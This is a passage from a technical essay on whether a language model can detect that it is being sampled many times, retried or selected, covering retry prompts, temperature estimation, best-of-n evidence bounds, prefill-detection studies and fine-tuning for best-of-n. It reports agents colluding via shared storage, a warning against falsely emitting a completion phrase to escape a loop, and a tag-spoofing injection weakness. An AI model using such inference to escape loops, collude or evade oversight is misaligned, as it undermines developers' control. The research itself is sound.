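The candidate could have a companion too. Suppose each of fifty servers runs a monitoring program, and the orchestrator uses all fifty servers if n is 50 and one picked at random if n is 1. A monitor that detects a call should raise the probability of n = 50 from 10% to 84.7%, because the call was certain to arrive if n is 50 and had a 1 in 50 chance if n is 1. The candidate on that server has the same information, so it is hard to see why it should assign 10%. This seems to me the best reason to prefer 84.7%.

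### Conditioning on everything in the call

Neal's own proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, avoids both assumptions. An observer asks how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that someone exists with exactly the observer's memories and experiences. The observer leaves out the "indexical" fact that it is that person.

Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you, one of the subjects, get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on somebody getting this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects is 6.9%. But you also know your age, your school and your opinion of rice pudding, and the chance that a given subject matches all of that is tiny. A match is therefore almost exactly twenty times as likely with 20 subjects as with one, so the probability of 20 subjects becomes 9.5%,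 the same as under self-indication.

Candidates start without any of the details that always distinguish people from one another. Neal doubts that Beauty could have exactly the same experiences on two days, even in principle. Fifty calls with the same prompt come very close to this, because apart from rounding they run the same computation until the first random token. Before that token, a call with this prompt is certain to exist whether n is 1 or 50, so Neal's method gives 10%.

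The probability that n = 50 rises as the candidate writes. Let ε be the probability that a single call would produce the text so far. The chance that at least one of fifty calls produces it is 1 − (1 − ε)^50, which is close to 50ε when ε is small. The probability that n = 50 rises to 18.2% when ε is 1/2, 52.5% when ε is 1/10 and 84.4% when ε is 1/1000. A few sentences sampled at a temperature of 1.0 usually have a probability far below 1/1000, so nearly every candidate ends up at 84.7%.

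This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof concerns the chance that a particular call writes y, while Neal's method uses the chance that some call does. But Neal's method has an awkward consequence for candidates. Before its first token, a model could foresee that almost any text it wrote, even a string of random digits, would raise its probability from 10% to 84.7%. If every likely observation would raise a probability to the same figure, it is natural to think that the probability should have started there, as it does under self-indication.

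### Leaks through the prompt and the temperature

All of this assumes that the orchestrator changes nothing when it draws more samples. In practice, it may try to avoid getting fifty identical plans, for example by varying the prompts so that one call asks for a cautious plan and another for an unusual one. Suppose a request for an unusual plan appears in 30% of multi-sample calls and 3% of single calls. Such a request would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, or 2.3 nats, and would raise the probability of n = 50 from 84.7% to 98.2%. Wording that is equally common in both kinds of call would provide no evidence, however odd it looked.

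*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) describes raising the temperature as the standard way to get variety. The paper studied pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, for four models on coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks. The best mixture of temperatures beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Tuning the single temperature to K removed most of this advantage. If a developer tunes the temperature this way, it becomes evidence about the number of samples.

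The best sampling temperature usually rises with the number of attempts. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, cites results for Codex, an early code-writing model, whose best temperature was about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. For any single task, the best temperature doesn't depend on the number of attempts, because it is the one with the highest chance of success per attempt. It can change when a developer sets one temperature for many tasks. With a hundred attempts, the easy tasks are nearly certain to succeed anyway, so the best temperature depends on the hard ones, which often benefit from more randomness. Jeong also constructs a case where the best temperature falls as attempts increase. A high temperature is therefore only moderate evidence of many attempts, even for a model that could detect its own temperature.

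### Can a model tell its own temperature?

The program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network never receives the setting as an input, but it does receive the tokens that the setting helped to select. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) shows how to estimate the temperature from those tokens and the model's scores for all the alternatives. The best estimate is the temperature at which the total score of the chosen tokens equals the total expected at that temperature.

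Mikhaylovskiy tested whether temperature can be estimated from text, using 200-token texts from small and medium-sized models. Estimates that used a model's own scores were close to the true temperature for most models, except at the low and high ends of the range. At very low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so the text can't be used to tell them apart. Over much of the range, the text therefore contains information about the temperature, but an outside program with access to the scores calculated these estimates. A model answering a question in words may be unable to do the same.

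In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) report that Google's Gemini models usually denied having a temperature when asked directly. They then asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered low. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They offer it as a conceptual example and note that Gemini's answers were not always right.

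Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this resembles someone reading their own temperature off a thermometer. They would count a report as introspection only if it came from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested two GPT and two Gemini models at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

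In a second experiment, Song and colleagues used sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared each model's judgement of its own sentence's temperature with judgements by the same model in a separate call and by other models. The separate call and the other models also saw the original request. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

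A candidate could look for evidence of selection by estimating the temperature from its own text, which takes no privileged access, so the chance-level accuracy is the more damaging result. It comes from mid-2025 models judging one sentence at a time, much less text than Mikhaylovskiy's 200 tokens, so newer models with longer outputs might do better. The prompt's wording could still mislead the disk-space agent. If asked for an unusual plan, it might mistake the plan's oddness for a sign of high temperature.

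Developers can't change the temperature of many current models, including Anthropic's recent ones, so the temperature can't reveal anything about n. A single call and a batch of fifty run at the same temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message for a temperature of 0.1, with only the default of 1 allowed. Developers who run open-weight models on their own machines can still choose any temperature.

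## What do retry notes, error messages and scores reveal to the model?

A *trace* is anything a model can read during a call that is evidence of sampling, scoring or retrying outside that call. An informed retry gives the model a trace that it wouldn't get when writing one of several parallel candidates. Suppose the disk-space agent's prompt ends with a note that the last plan freed 12 gigabytes and the target is 20. The model can infer that an earlier plan failed and that the program measures how many gigabytes a plan frees. It can't tell from the note whether that plan was the first, whether other calls are writing plans at the same time, or how many more failures the program will allow.

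| Trace | What it shows | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt counter | That a loop exists, and how many attempts came before | Why they failed, and usually the retry cap |
| Validation or test error | That an output failed, and one rule it broke | The other rules, and the number of failures |
| Pasted failed attempt | What an earlier call wrote | Any other failed attempts |
| Score or grader comment | That something grades the outputs, and often by what criteria | Rival candidates' scores, and the final ranking |
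| Progress file | What earlier sessions finished or failed to finish | Sessions that wrote nothing down |
| Version history | The order and content of saved changes | Work that someone discarded or never saved |
| Leftover files | That something worked here before | What made them, and whether it passed |
| Prompt fed back at the exit | That the program restarts the model | How many rounds remain |

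Nearly all of these come from attempts made one after another, so they provide no information about parallel candidates.

### Retry prompts in use

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) prints the full retry prompt of a system for web development. A coding agent writes a feature, a set of browser tests checks it, and the agent gets one more attempt if a test fails. The retry prompt first states that the tests failed after the model's previous changes, then lists the test errors in shortened form. To shorten them, the system removes colour codes, repeated messages and lines about the testing software's internals, then cuts the rest at 3,000 characters. This usually leaves 5 to 15 lines for each failing test, including the expected value, the actual value and the line of the test that failed.

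WatchPoint then adds observations from two scripts that a second model writes. One script opens the page in a browser and the other inspects the files and the server. The prompt ends with a fixed statement that the model's implementation is close and a request for minimal fixes.

A model reading this prompt can see exactly which check failed, but not that this is its last attempt or what happens if it fails again. Each project in the benchmark has 20 tasks in sequence, and if the model fails a task twice, the program skips all the later ones.

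LangChain, another library for building programs around language models, has two simpler retry templates. Both contain the original prompt, the failed output, a statement that the output didn't satisfy the prompt's constraints, and a request to try again. One also includes the error message. Each retry prompt contains only the most recent failed output, so if a developer raises the retry limit above its default of one, the prompt for the fifth attempt has the same format as the prompt for the second. Neither prompt includes the retry limit.

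An error message can reveal a rule that the original prompt left out. Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* describes a library that makes models return data in a fixed format. When an output breaks a rule, the library adds the error to the prompt and asks for a correction. In the documentation's example, the user enters a product with a price of −5, but the program accepts only prices above zero. Once the error message reveals this rule, the model can satisfy it only by changing the user's figure. The disk-space agent is in a similar position if it learns that its plan must free 20 gigabytes and the disposable files add up to 12. Instructor also keeps a numbered list of failed attempts, but it sends this list to the calling program after the last retry fails.

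Pydantic's *Retries*, part of the documentation for a library that runs agents, lists eight layers at which a program can retry something, five of them invisible to the model. Some of these five only resend a request after a network fault, which matters little here because the model may not have written anything. But one lets a developer's code reject a finished response and request another, with up to 100 attempts per step. In this blind retry loop, the message history keeps only the response that the code accepts.

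The model receives feedback in the other three layers. Pydantic records the retry number and the limit but doesn't send either to the model. A developer who wanted the model to have them would need to add them to the feedback text.

### New information or another try

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes retries that bring in an outside observation, such as a compiler message or a failed test, from retries that only repeat the request. A critique from a second model call counts as an outside observation only if that call had access to something new. Jarmak cites experiments in which 2023 models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse, but reliable feedback helped. Newer models may behave differently.

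Yang and colleagues' results weakly support this view. When the prompt included the scripts' observations, 38 of 66 retried tasks passed (57.6%). In a separate run on the same kinds of project, the model saw only the test errors, and 45.1% passed. With samples this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

The distinction matters less to a model trying to work out whether it is in a loop. LangChain's bare request to try again shows as clearly as WatchPoint's error report that an earlier attempt failed. The error report also shows at least part of what the selector checks. Jarmak notes that an evaluator may use hidden tests for the final score and keep their results out of the correction loop. A model can then fix every error it has seen and still fail the hidden tests.

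Jarmak recommends that feedback include the command that ran, the version it ran on, the exit status, the failed check, any resource limit the run hit, and a pointer to the full record. Such feedback would reveal more about the selector than the other designs do. If the agent can open the full record, it may also learn how many attempts came before it.

### Scores and grader comments

A prompt can reveal scoring before the model has written anything. In a post on long-running agents, Anthropic describes a loop where one agent designs a web page and another grades it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Both agents had these criteria in their prompts from the start. The first designs were noticeably better than those from a model prompted without the criteria, which suggests that the criteria changed the model's outputs before it received any feedback.

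The grader then sent its assessment back to the designer, over 5 to 15 rounds. The designer's instructions were to refine its current approach if the scores were rising and to try a different one if they weren't. The designer could therefore infer that there would be several rounds and compare its scores across them, but it couldn't see which version a person would prefer at the end. The engineer who built the loop regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, even though scores generally rose.

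Scores also depend on the grader's quality. In a related loop for building whole applications, an early grader found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. A model that received such an approval would have learned only that its output passed, not whether it was good.

One kind of prompt reveals parallel candidates by listing them. DSPy's MultiChainComparison module takes several answers that a program has already collected, three by default, puts each in a numbered field of a new prompt, and asks for one combined answer. The model writing that answer can count the earlier ones, but the prompts that produced them did not show that there were others.

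### Files and repeated prompts

An agent that starts with an empty context can still find traces of earlier passes on disk. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a loop that adds an entry to a progress file after each pass and marks tasks as done, failed or blocked. The agent can count the entries to get a minimum number of earlier passes, provided each pass writes only one. A long version history is weak evidence of a loop, because almost every software project has a version history and a hundred saved changes could be the work of a team. Several failed versions of the same function within an hour would be much stronger evidence.

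In Anthropic's plugin for Ralph loops, the *Ralph Loop Command* file tells Claude that the same prompt will return when it tries to exit, and that its earlier work will be visible in the files and git history. Claude has this information from the first pass. The file also tells Claude not to output the completion phrase falsely to escape the loop, so Claude can read what ends the loop, which the retry prompts above don't reveal.

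Programs that run candidates in parallel often remove the evidence that there was more than one. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* describes a tool that starts several coding agents on one task, each in its own isolated copy of the project. The tool scores their work using tests, style checks, the size of the change and a judge model. It merges the winner into the project and deletes the other copies, so an agent that works on the project later will find only the winning change.

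If candidates share storage, however, they may find each other while still running. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other through shared storage.

### How much a note should change the odds

Suppose that 10% of calls with a certain kind of prompt belong to a retry loop, and that a note saying an earlier output failed appears in 60% of looped calls and 1% of single calls. The likelihood ratio in favor of a loop, given the note, is 60, or about 4.1 nats of evidence.

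Out of 1,000 calls, 100 are looped, and 60 of these contain the note. Of the 900 single calls, 9 contain it. A call with the note therefore has a 60 in 69 chance, or about 87%, of being looped.

The absence of a note is much weaker evidence than its presence. Of the 931 calls without a note, 40 are looped, so the probability of a loop falls only from 10% to 4.3%. If half of looped calls left no trace and single calls never contained one, finding no trace would lower the probability to 50/950, or 5.3%.

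It is realistic for half the attempts in a loop to contain no sign of it. WatchPoint allows one retry, so at least half of its attempts are first attempts, which can't contain an error report about an earlier one. In the parallel and blind loops, no call contains any sign of the loop.

The 87% depends on how often the note appears in single calls, and people often paste error messages into a prompt to ask for help. If similar text appeared in 5% of single calls instead of 1%, there would be 45 such calls, and the probability of a loop would be 60/105, or 57%. The model also shouldn't count related traces as separate evidence. If a program always writes an error message and a progress entry together, finding the second after the first doesn't make a loop any more likely.

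### What "attempt 9" implies

As another illustration, suppose the prompt contains "attempt 9" and the model starts with a uniform prior on the pass rate w, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A run reaches its ninth attempt only if the first eight fail, which has probability (1 − w)^8 if the pass rate stays the same. Multiplying the prior by this probability and rescaling gives the density 9(1 − w)^8. Its mean is 1/10, so the model should expect a 10% chance of passing this time.

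After k failures and no successes, the expected success rate is 1/(k + 2), which is 1/3 after one failure and 1/10 after eight. LangChain's prompt is the same after one failure as after eight, so the model can't tell from it which figure applies. Unlike the estimates of n in a parallel batch, this estimate doesn't depend on whether the model reasons about requests or calls, because a run can reach its ninth attempt only once.

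The result depends on the prior. If the prior favors easy checks, with density 9w^8 and mean 9/10, eight failures lower the expected pass rate only to 1/2. The calculation also assumes that earlier failures don't change the pass rate, which is true of blind retries but often false when the prompt includes useful feedback. "Attempt 9" also may not mean that eight attempts failed. If a program numbers the candidates in a parallel batch, the number gives no information about whether the other eight passed, and with a uniform prior the expected pass rate stays at 1/2.

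If the disk-space example's pass rate stayed at 3% and there were no retry limit, 78% of runs would reach a ninth attempt. A retry counter would then be useful evidence that modest plans rarely meet the target. When modest plans rarely pass, excessive ones can make up most of those that do.

### Stale, borrowed and invented traces

A trace can be genuine but out of date. Pydantic keeps failed attempts in the message history, so a later run that reuses the history shows them to the model again unless the developer filters them out. The model may then take a failure from a finished task as evidence about the current one. But filtering can also remove evidence of a loop that is still running.

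Feedback can also describe the wrong thing. Jarmak warns that a program may attach an old test result to changed code if it identifies the work only by a task or branch name. Some of WatchPoint's scripts opened the wrong address and reported what they found there. With a stronger coding model, adding the scripts' observations lowered the share of tasks that passed within two attempts from 44.5% to 37.7%. Yang and colleagues partly blame such errors, but the drop was within the normal variation between runs, so this explanation is uncertain.

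Some error messages are part of the task itself. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), coding agents face faults such as a git command that fails once and then works. The agent can see that it is retrying the command, but this doesn't show that an orchestrator is retrying the agent. Agents also don't always act on what errors show. Among runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6%, yet in 33.5% it carried on until its budget ran out.

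A program can also put false statements in a retry prompt without anyone intending to deceive the model. An early version of WatchPoint used a model to interpret the browser's observations before passing them on. On a calculator project, that model reported a page titled "Blog" and server errors that didn't exist. First-attempt passes on the project fell from 11 of 20 tasks to 4. Yang and colleagues then removed the interpretation step and passed on the scripts' raw output. They kept the statement that the model's implementation is close, which appears however badly the attempt failed.

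The writer of a prompt can put "attempt 9" in a first call, perhaps to make the model more careful, or leave the number out of the ninth call. The model can't check whether such a note is true unless it has access to files or records that the writer doesn't control.

For most feedback on a final answer, Pydantic adds a line to tell the model that the message comes from the application's validation, not the user, and puts the details between special tags. This is useful because an error message may quote the rejected output, which may in turn quote text from an untrusted source. However, Pydantic inserts the details unchanged, so a quoted passage that contains a copy of the closing tag could make the text after it look as if it came from someone else.

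## Can a model tell that its own earlier turns were picked from many?

Suppose the disk-space agent works in stages. At each stage, the orchestrator draws 16 plans, carries out the one that frees the most space, and adds only that plan and its result to the next prompt. The prompt contains no retry notes or scores. By the fifth stage, it contains four of the agent's earlier turns, each selected from 16 plans.

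Selection changes the prompt here, because it determines which plans are in the history. The proof that a candidate can't detect a later selection therefore doesn't apply, since it compares calls that have the same prompt. At stage five, the model can learn about the selection from a plan that the orchestrator has carried out, as any other reader of that plan could.

### The evidence in one picked turn

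A nat is a unit of evidence, equal to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and nats from separate turns can be added together. If selection produces output y with probability q(y) and a single call produces it with probability π(y), then y provides log(q(y)/π(y)) nats of evidence for selection. The average of this over the outputs that selection produces is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from π:

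D = sum over y of q(y) × log(q(y)/π(y)).

For best-of-n, let v be the share of the model's possible outputs for a prompt that would score lower than the one in the history. If no single output is at all likely, a single call gives every value of v between 0 and 1 the same density. The highest of n draws has density n·v^(n−1), which is therefore also the likelihood ratio. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

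D = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.62 at n = 100.

The evidence from a single turn varies a lot around the average. With n = 16, a plan that beats 95% of what the model might have written has a likelihood ratio of 16 × 0.95^15 = 7.4, or 2.0 nats in favor of selection. A plan that beats only half has a ratio of about 0.0005, or 7.6 nats against. A turn can provide at most log 16 = 2.8 nats in favor, but unlimited evidence against. If the orchestrator makes only one call per stage, each turn provides an average of 12.2 nats against best-of-16. A reader who could do this calculation would therefore usually rule out selection much faster than they could establish it.

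### Why the formula is an upper bound

Many papers used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. A single call returns it half the time, so seeing it can at most double the odds that the output was selected from many. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps rising with n.

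The formula overstates the divergence here because it assumes each output has its own exact rank. An output with a substantial probability covers a range of ranks, and a reader who sees it can't tell where in that range the winning draw fell. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If n is 16 and δ is one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

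A long deletion plan easily meets this condition, but many of an agent's turns are short commands that may not. When Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model on questions such as the capital of France, the formula's estimate was much too high. If the disk-space agent would list the largest folders first in nearly every call, finding that command in the history is almost no evidence that the turn was selected.

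A reader who notices only some features of a turn also gets less evidence. In the original example with fifty plans, a reader who can tell only whether a plan is excessive and whether it meets the target gets 2.27 nats on average, compared with a limit of 2.93.

The limit also holds if a judge model compares the candidates directly instead of scoring them. Best-of-n picks an output from the top of its ranking whenever the batch contains one, and no other way of choosing among n independent draws can favor a group of outputs more strongly.

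Blind retries make every passing output 1/w times as likely, where w is the pass rate, so each accepted turn provides exactly log(1/w) nats of evidence for a retry loop. That is 3.5 nats when w is 3% and 0.11 when w is 90%. A single turn in the history that would have failed the check rules out the loop.

Beirami and colleagues also show how to estimate this quantity without knowing w. If the program accepts the Mth attempt, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals log(1/w) on average. For a plan accepted on the ninth attempt, the estimate is 2.7 nats. The orchestrator can calculate this from its records, but a model that sees only the accepted plan can't, because it doesn't have M.

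### How the evidence adds up

Beirami and colleagues prove that when a program selects a response block by block, the divergence is at most the formula's value times the expected number of blocks. The same reasoning applies to an agent's turns. The computer's replies add no evidence, because a given command gets the same reply whether or not a program selected the command.

A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a program is selecting each turn needs log 99 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence to reach even odds.

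| Selection at each turn | Average nats per turn | Turns needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 24 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 3 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 2 |
| Retry until a pass, w = 3% | 3.51 | 2 |

With so few turns, the result depends partly on luck. Three picked turns at n = 16 bring the reader to even odds or better about 76% of the time, and eight turns at n = 4 do so about 63% of the time.

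These figures apply only to a reader who knows both what the selector measures and what else the model might have written. An outside program could learn what else the model might have written by sending the recorded prompt to the same model a few hundred times and ranking the results, but an agent in the middle of its task has only the plan that was selected.

A single turn provides no evidence if the model knows nothing about the selector. If every ranking of the outputs is equally likely, the winner is effectively a random candidate, which has the same distribution as the output of a single call. Several turns can provide some evidence, because a fixed selector pushes them all in the same direction. The disk-space agent might notice that four plans in a row each freed a lot of space. But the disk might contain very large files, so the agent would need to know that these amounts were unusual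 for its own plans on this disk.

### Picked turns in a working agent

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes four or eight actions at each turn of a task in a computer terminal, and a stronger model picks the one most likely to make real progress. Only that action and its result enter the context, so the history contains only actions that were picked from several.

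Compared with a random choice from the same candidates, the picks more often edited a file or ran a test, and less often only read something. Runs were also shorter with selection. K2-Horizon, one of the two models tested, averaged 69.5 turns without selection, 41 with four candidates per turn and about 35 with eight.

By the formula, 41 turns of best-of-4 could provide up to 26 nats of evidence, enough to overcome almost any initial doubt. The features a model could recognize without knowing its own distribution provide far less. On 36 hard tasks, a judge model found K2-Horizon stuck in a loop of repeated actions in 24% of runs without selection and 10% with four candidates. A history without a loop is therefore only 0.90/0.76 = 1.18 times as likely under selection as without it, which is 0.17 nats for the whole run. A short history full of edits and tests might also mean the task was easy.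 Bhandari and colleagues didn't test whether the model noticed anything.

### Detecting inserted text

To use its earlier turns as evidence, a model needs some sense of what it would normally write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related ability in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to distinguish what it wrote from a prefill, which is text that a developer puts in the model's turn.

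The researchers used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings of the question, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual preference into its reasoning, the opening words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. After the model had continued the conversation, they asked it whether any of its earlier content had been inserted, and required an immediate answer of "me" or "not me".

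Opus 4.5 detected 34% of inserted reasoning, 35% of inserted openings and 9% of inserted earlier turns when the text argued against its preference. It never denied writing text that it had written. Four of the eight models tested detected almost none of the inserted text.

The 9% figure is the most relevant to an agent, because an agent's history consists of complete turns. Wang and colleagues got much higher rates with other prompts, including about 95% for inserted reasoning. But when Opus explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure in 97% of cases, mainly a visible "thinking" tag that it seldom writes for casual questions. For complete earlier turns, letting the model reason or describing the trick in detail raised its balanced accuracy to about 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on inserted text and on its own text, so guessing would score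 50%.

In these main tests, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate call that told it which side to argue. When other models reworded the text, the odds that Opus would detect it rose almost fivefold. When Wang and colleagues instead gave the tested model five of its own normal answers to imitate, detection by Opus fell to 6% for reasoning and 0% for openings and earlier turns. A picked turn should be even harder to detect, because the model wrote it in response to the actual prompt, without examples to imitate.

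A model can also resist inserted text without detecting that it was inserted. Opus returned to its usual answer after 28% of the earlier turns that opposed it, while still saying that it had written those turns. In a further test on ethics and AI alignment, it resisted 87% of opposing inserted reasoning but detected the insertions at a rate close to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or described the text as its own mistake. If the orchestrator picks a plan to delete the photographs, a later call might describe the plan as an error without suspecting that a program chose it from many.

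### Misleading signs in longer histories

Wang and colleagues also showed models long transcripts, some written by the model itself and some by other models. When asked directly whether someone had inserted the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on software repairs and 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on repairs and 74% on chats. When the question didn't mention insertion, most results were close to chance.

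Some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini once claimed a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process. This bias would make selection harder for a model to notice. Selectors usually favor success, so a long series of successes is some evidence that its turns were selected, but a model with this bias would tend to treat the series as its ordinary work.

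Formatting also affected attribution. The testing software had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. An orchestrator that stores candidates and copies the winner into the next prompt could accidentally leave similar marks. These wouldn't by themselves show that a message had been picked from many, because an ordinary program that saves and reloads conversations might leave the same marks.

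In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations with text from other sources. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at detecting the replaced turns. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced turn as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But the original turns came from public datasets, not from the models being tested, so a model could succeed by noticing that one turn didn't match its neighbors. If a program selects every turn by the same rule, there may be no such mismatch.

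When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of each model's replies explicitly mentioned tampering.

### What happens inside the model

Studies of whether models recognize their own text disagree. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites several earlier successes. In one, the chat version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recognized its own writing in various tasks, but the version without chat training did poorly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), however, most models scored below the 90% they could have reached by always denying authorship. When asked which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance.

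G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition in the model's predictions instead of its answers. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts from all five models, and each had its lowest entropy when reading its own. Across their experiments, they report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text. The gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

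Part of the effect comes from an internal surprise signal, which tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. G. and Lindsey altered the activations of Llama-3.1-70B to imitate different levels of this signal. Higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and lower surprise reduced it.

A model's low surprise at a text is still an unreliable sign that it wrote the text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared news summaries written by people with those written by models. The human summaries tended to be more predictable to one model, Ministral-3-8B, than its own summaries were.

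If the selector's score is unrelated to how probable the wording is, a picked turn is no more surprising on average than any other candidate. A plan to delete the photographs might contain a folder name that the model had given a probability of 2%, but ordinary sampling produces many tokens that unlikely in any long text.

Explicit reports seem to use a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then say whether the beginning of its answer had been prefilled. They paired open prompts such as "think of a food" with specific ones, such as a prompt about haggis. Chat models often settle on a topic before writing their first token, and the information stored while reading the prompt reflects that choice. When they replaced the information stored from the open prompt with information stored from the haggis prompt, the model wrongly reported that its own answer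 had been prefilled. They could produce this error in all eight topics they tried. In a second test, they gave the model the same open prompt but prefilled the answer with an opening about haggis. The model normally reported this prefill, but after the same replacement it said the answer had not been prefilled. This worked in all five topics tested.

The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The part of the change that affected the surprise signal did not affect the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the text with its stored intention only when it has to give a verdict.

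*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result in Claude models. Lindsey forced a model to answer with a random word, then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the word's concept to the model's activations from before the answer, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the concept after the answer had no such effect.

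### Why recognizing its own text isn't enough

These experiments use text that the model didn't write in response to the prompt it now sees. The text may come from a person, another model, or the same model following a different instruction. A picked turn, however, is the model's own response to its own prompt. A model that recognized its writing perfectly would correctly answer "me" for every turn in the history, whether the orchestrator had sampled one plan per stage or sixteen.

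Comparing a turn with a stored intention could still give the model a rough idea of how typical the turn is. G. and Lindsey found that even a model's own words raised its entropy when they departed from the topic it had planned. But all sixteen candidates at a stage start from the same prompt, and so from the same intention. If the winner departs from that intention, the model can't tell whether the orchestrator chose an unusual plan from a batch or drew a single plan that happened to be unusual.

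A series of such departures would be better evidence than a single one, particularly if the model had information about what the program measures. Suppose the disk-space agent's instructions state that the program records the gigabytes freed at each stage. The model could check whether its last four plans all freed more space than the plans it would normally propose. The experiments with inserted text suggest that current models would rarely check this unprompted, and don't show how accurate the check would be.

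## Can training make a model expect selection without any sign of it?

Suppose the disk-space agent's prompt contains only the user's request, with no retry note, score or earlier turn. The prompt then gives no evidence about n, but training may have fitted the model's weights, and so its outputs, to a program that samples many times. It could do this by rewarding outputs for how well a whole batch does, or by including text that describes such programs.

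### Fine-tuning for best-of-n

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It usually tries to make a single output as good as possible, even if a program will later draw 32 and keep one. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained models for the output that best-of-n returns. If BoN(π, x) is the distribution of winners when the policy π answers prompt x, the objective is to find the π that maximises

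J(π) = the average reward R(x, y), with y drawn from BoN(π, x).

A losing candidate's reward doesn't enter this average, so a bad candidate costs nothing if a good one wins.

Models learn by gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result. Choosing the highest score has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same and occasionally replaces it abruptly. Chow and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation, in which the probability that output y wins is proportional to π(y | x) × exp(λQ(y)). Q(y) is the share of the model's outputs that y matches or beats, and λ increases with n.

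The supervised version trains the model on expert answers so that best-of-n is more likely to select them, whereas ordinary supervised training makes the model more likely to write them. Its gradient raises the probability of expert answers and lowers the probability of answers that best-of-n already selects. The reinforcement-learning version uses no expert answers. It draws n outputs, uses a selector to pick one, and adjusts the model according to that output's reward.

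Chow and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. With 32 samples and a learned selector, accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. Training a variant on whether answers were actually correct raised pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is right, from 60.0% to 67.0%. On a programming test, another variant raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

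They conclude that the models learned to interleave their best responses with more diverse ones. A model can't alternate between the two in order, because it has no information about which of the 32 candidates it is generating. Instead, one policy has to spread its probability over several approaches, and random sampling produces the mixture. The evidence for this is also indirect, because it comes from the gains in pass@n. The variant that did best with the learned selector barely improved pass@n, so not every version of the training seems to produce the mixture.

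### Why this training favours long shots

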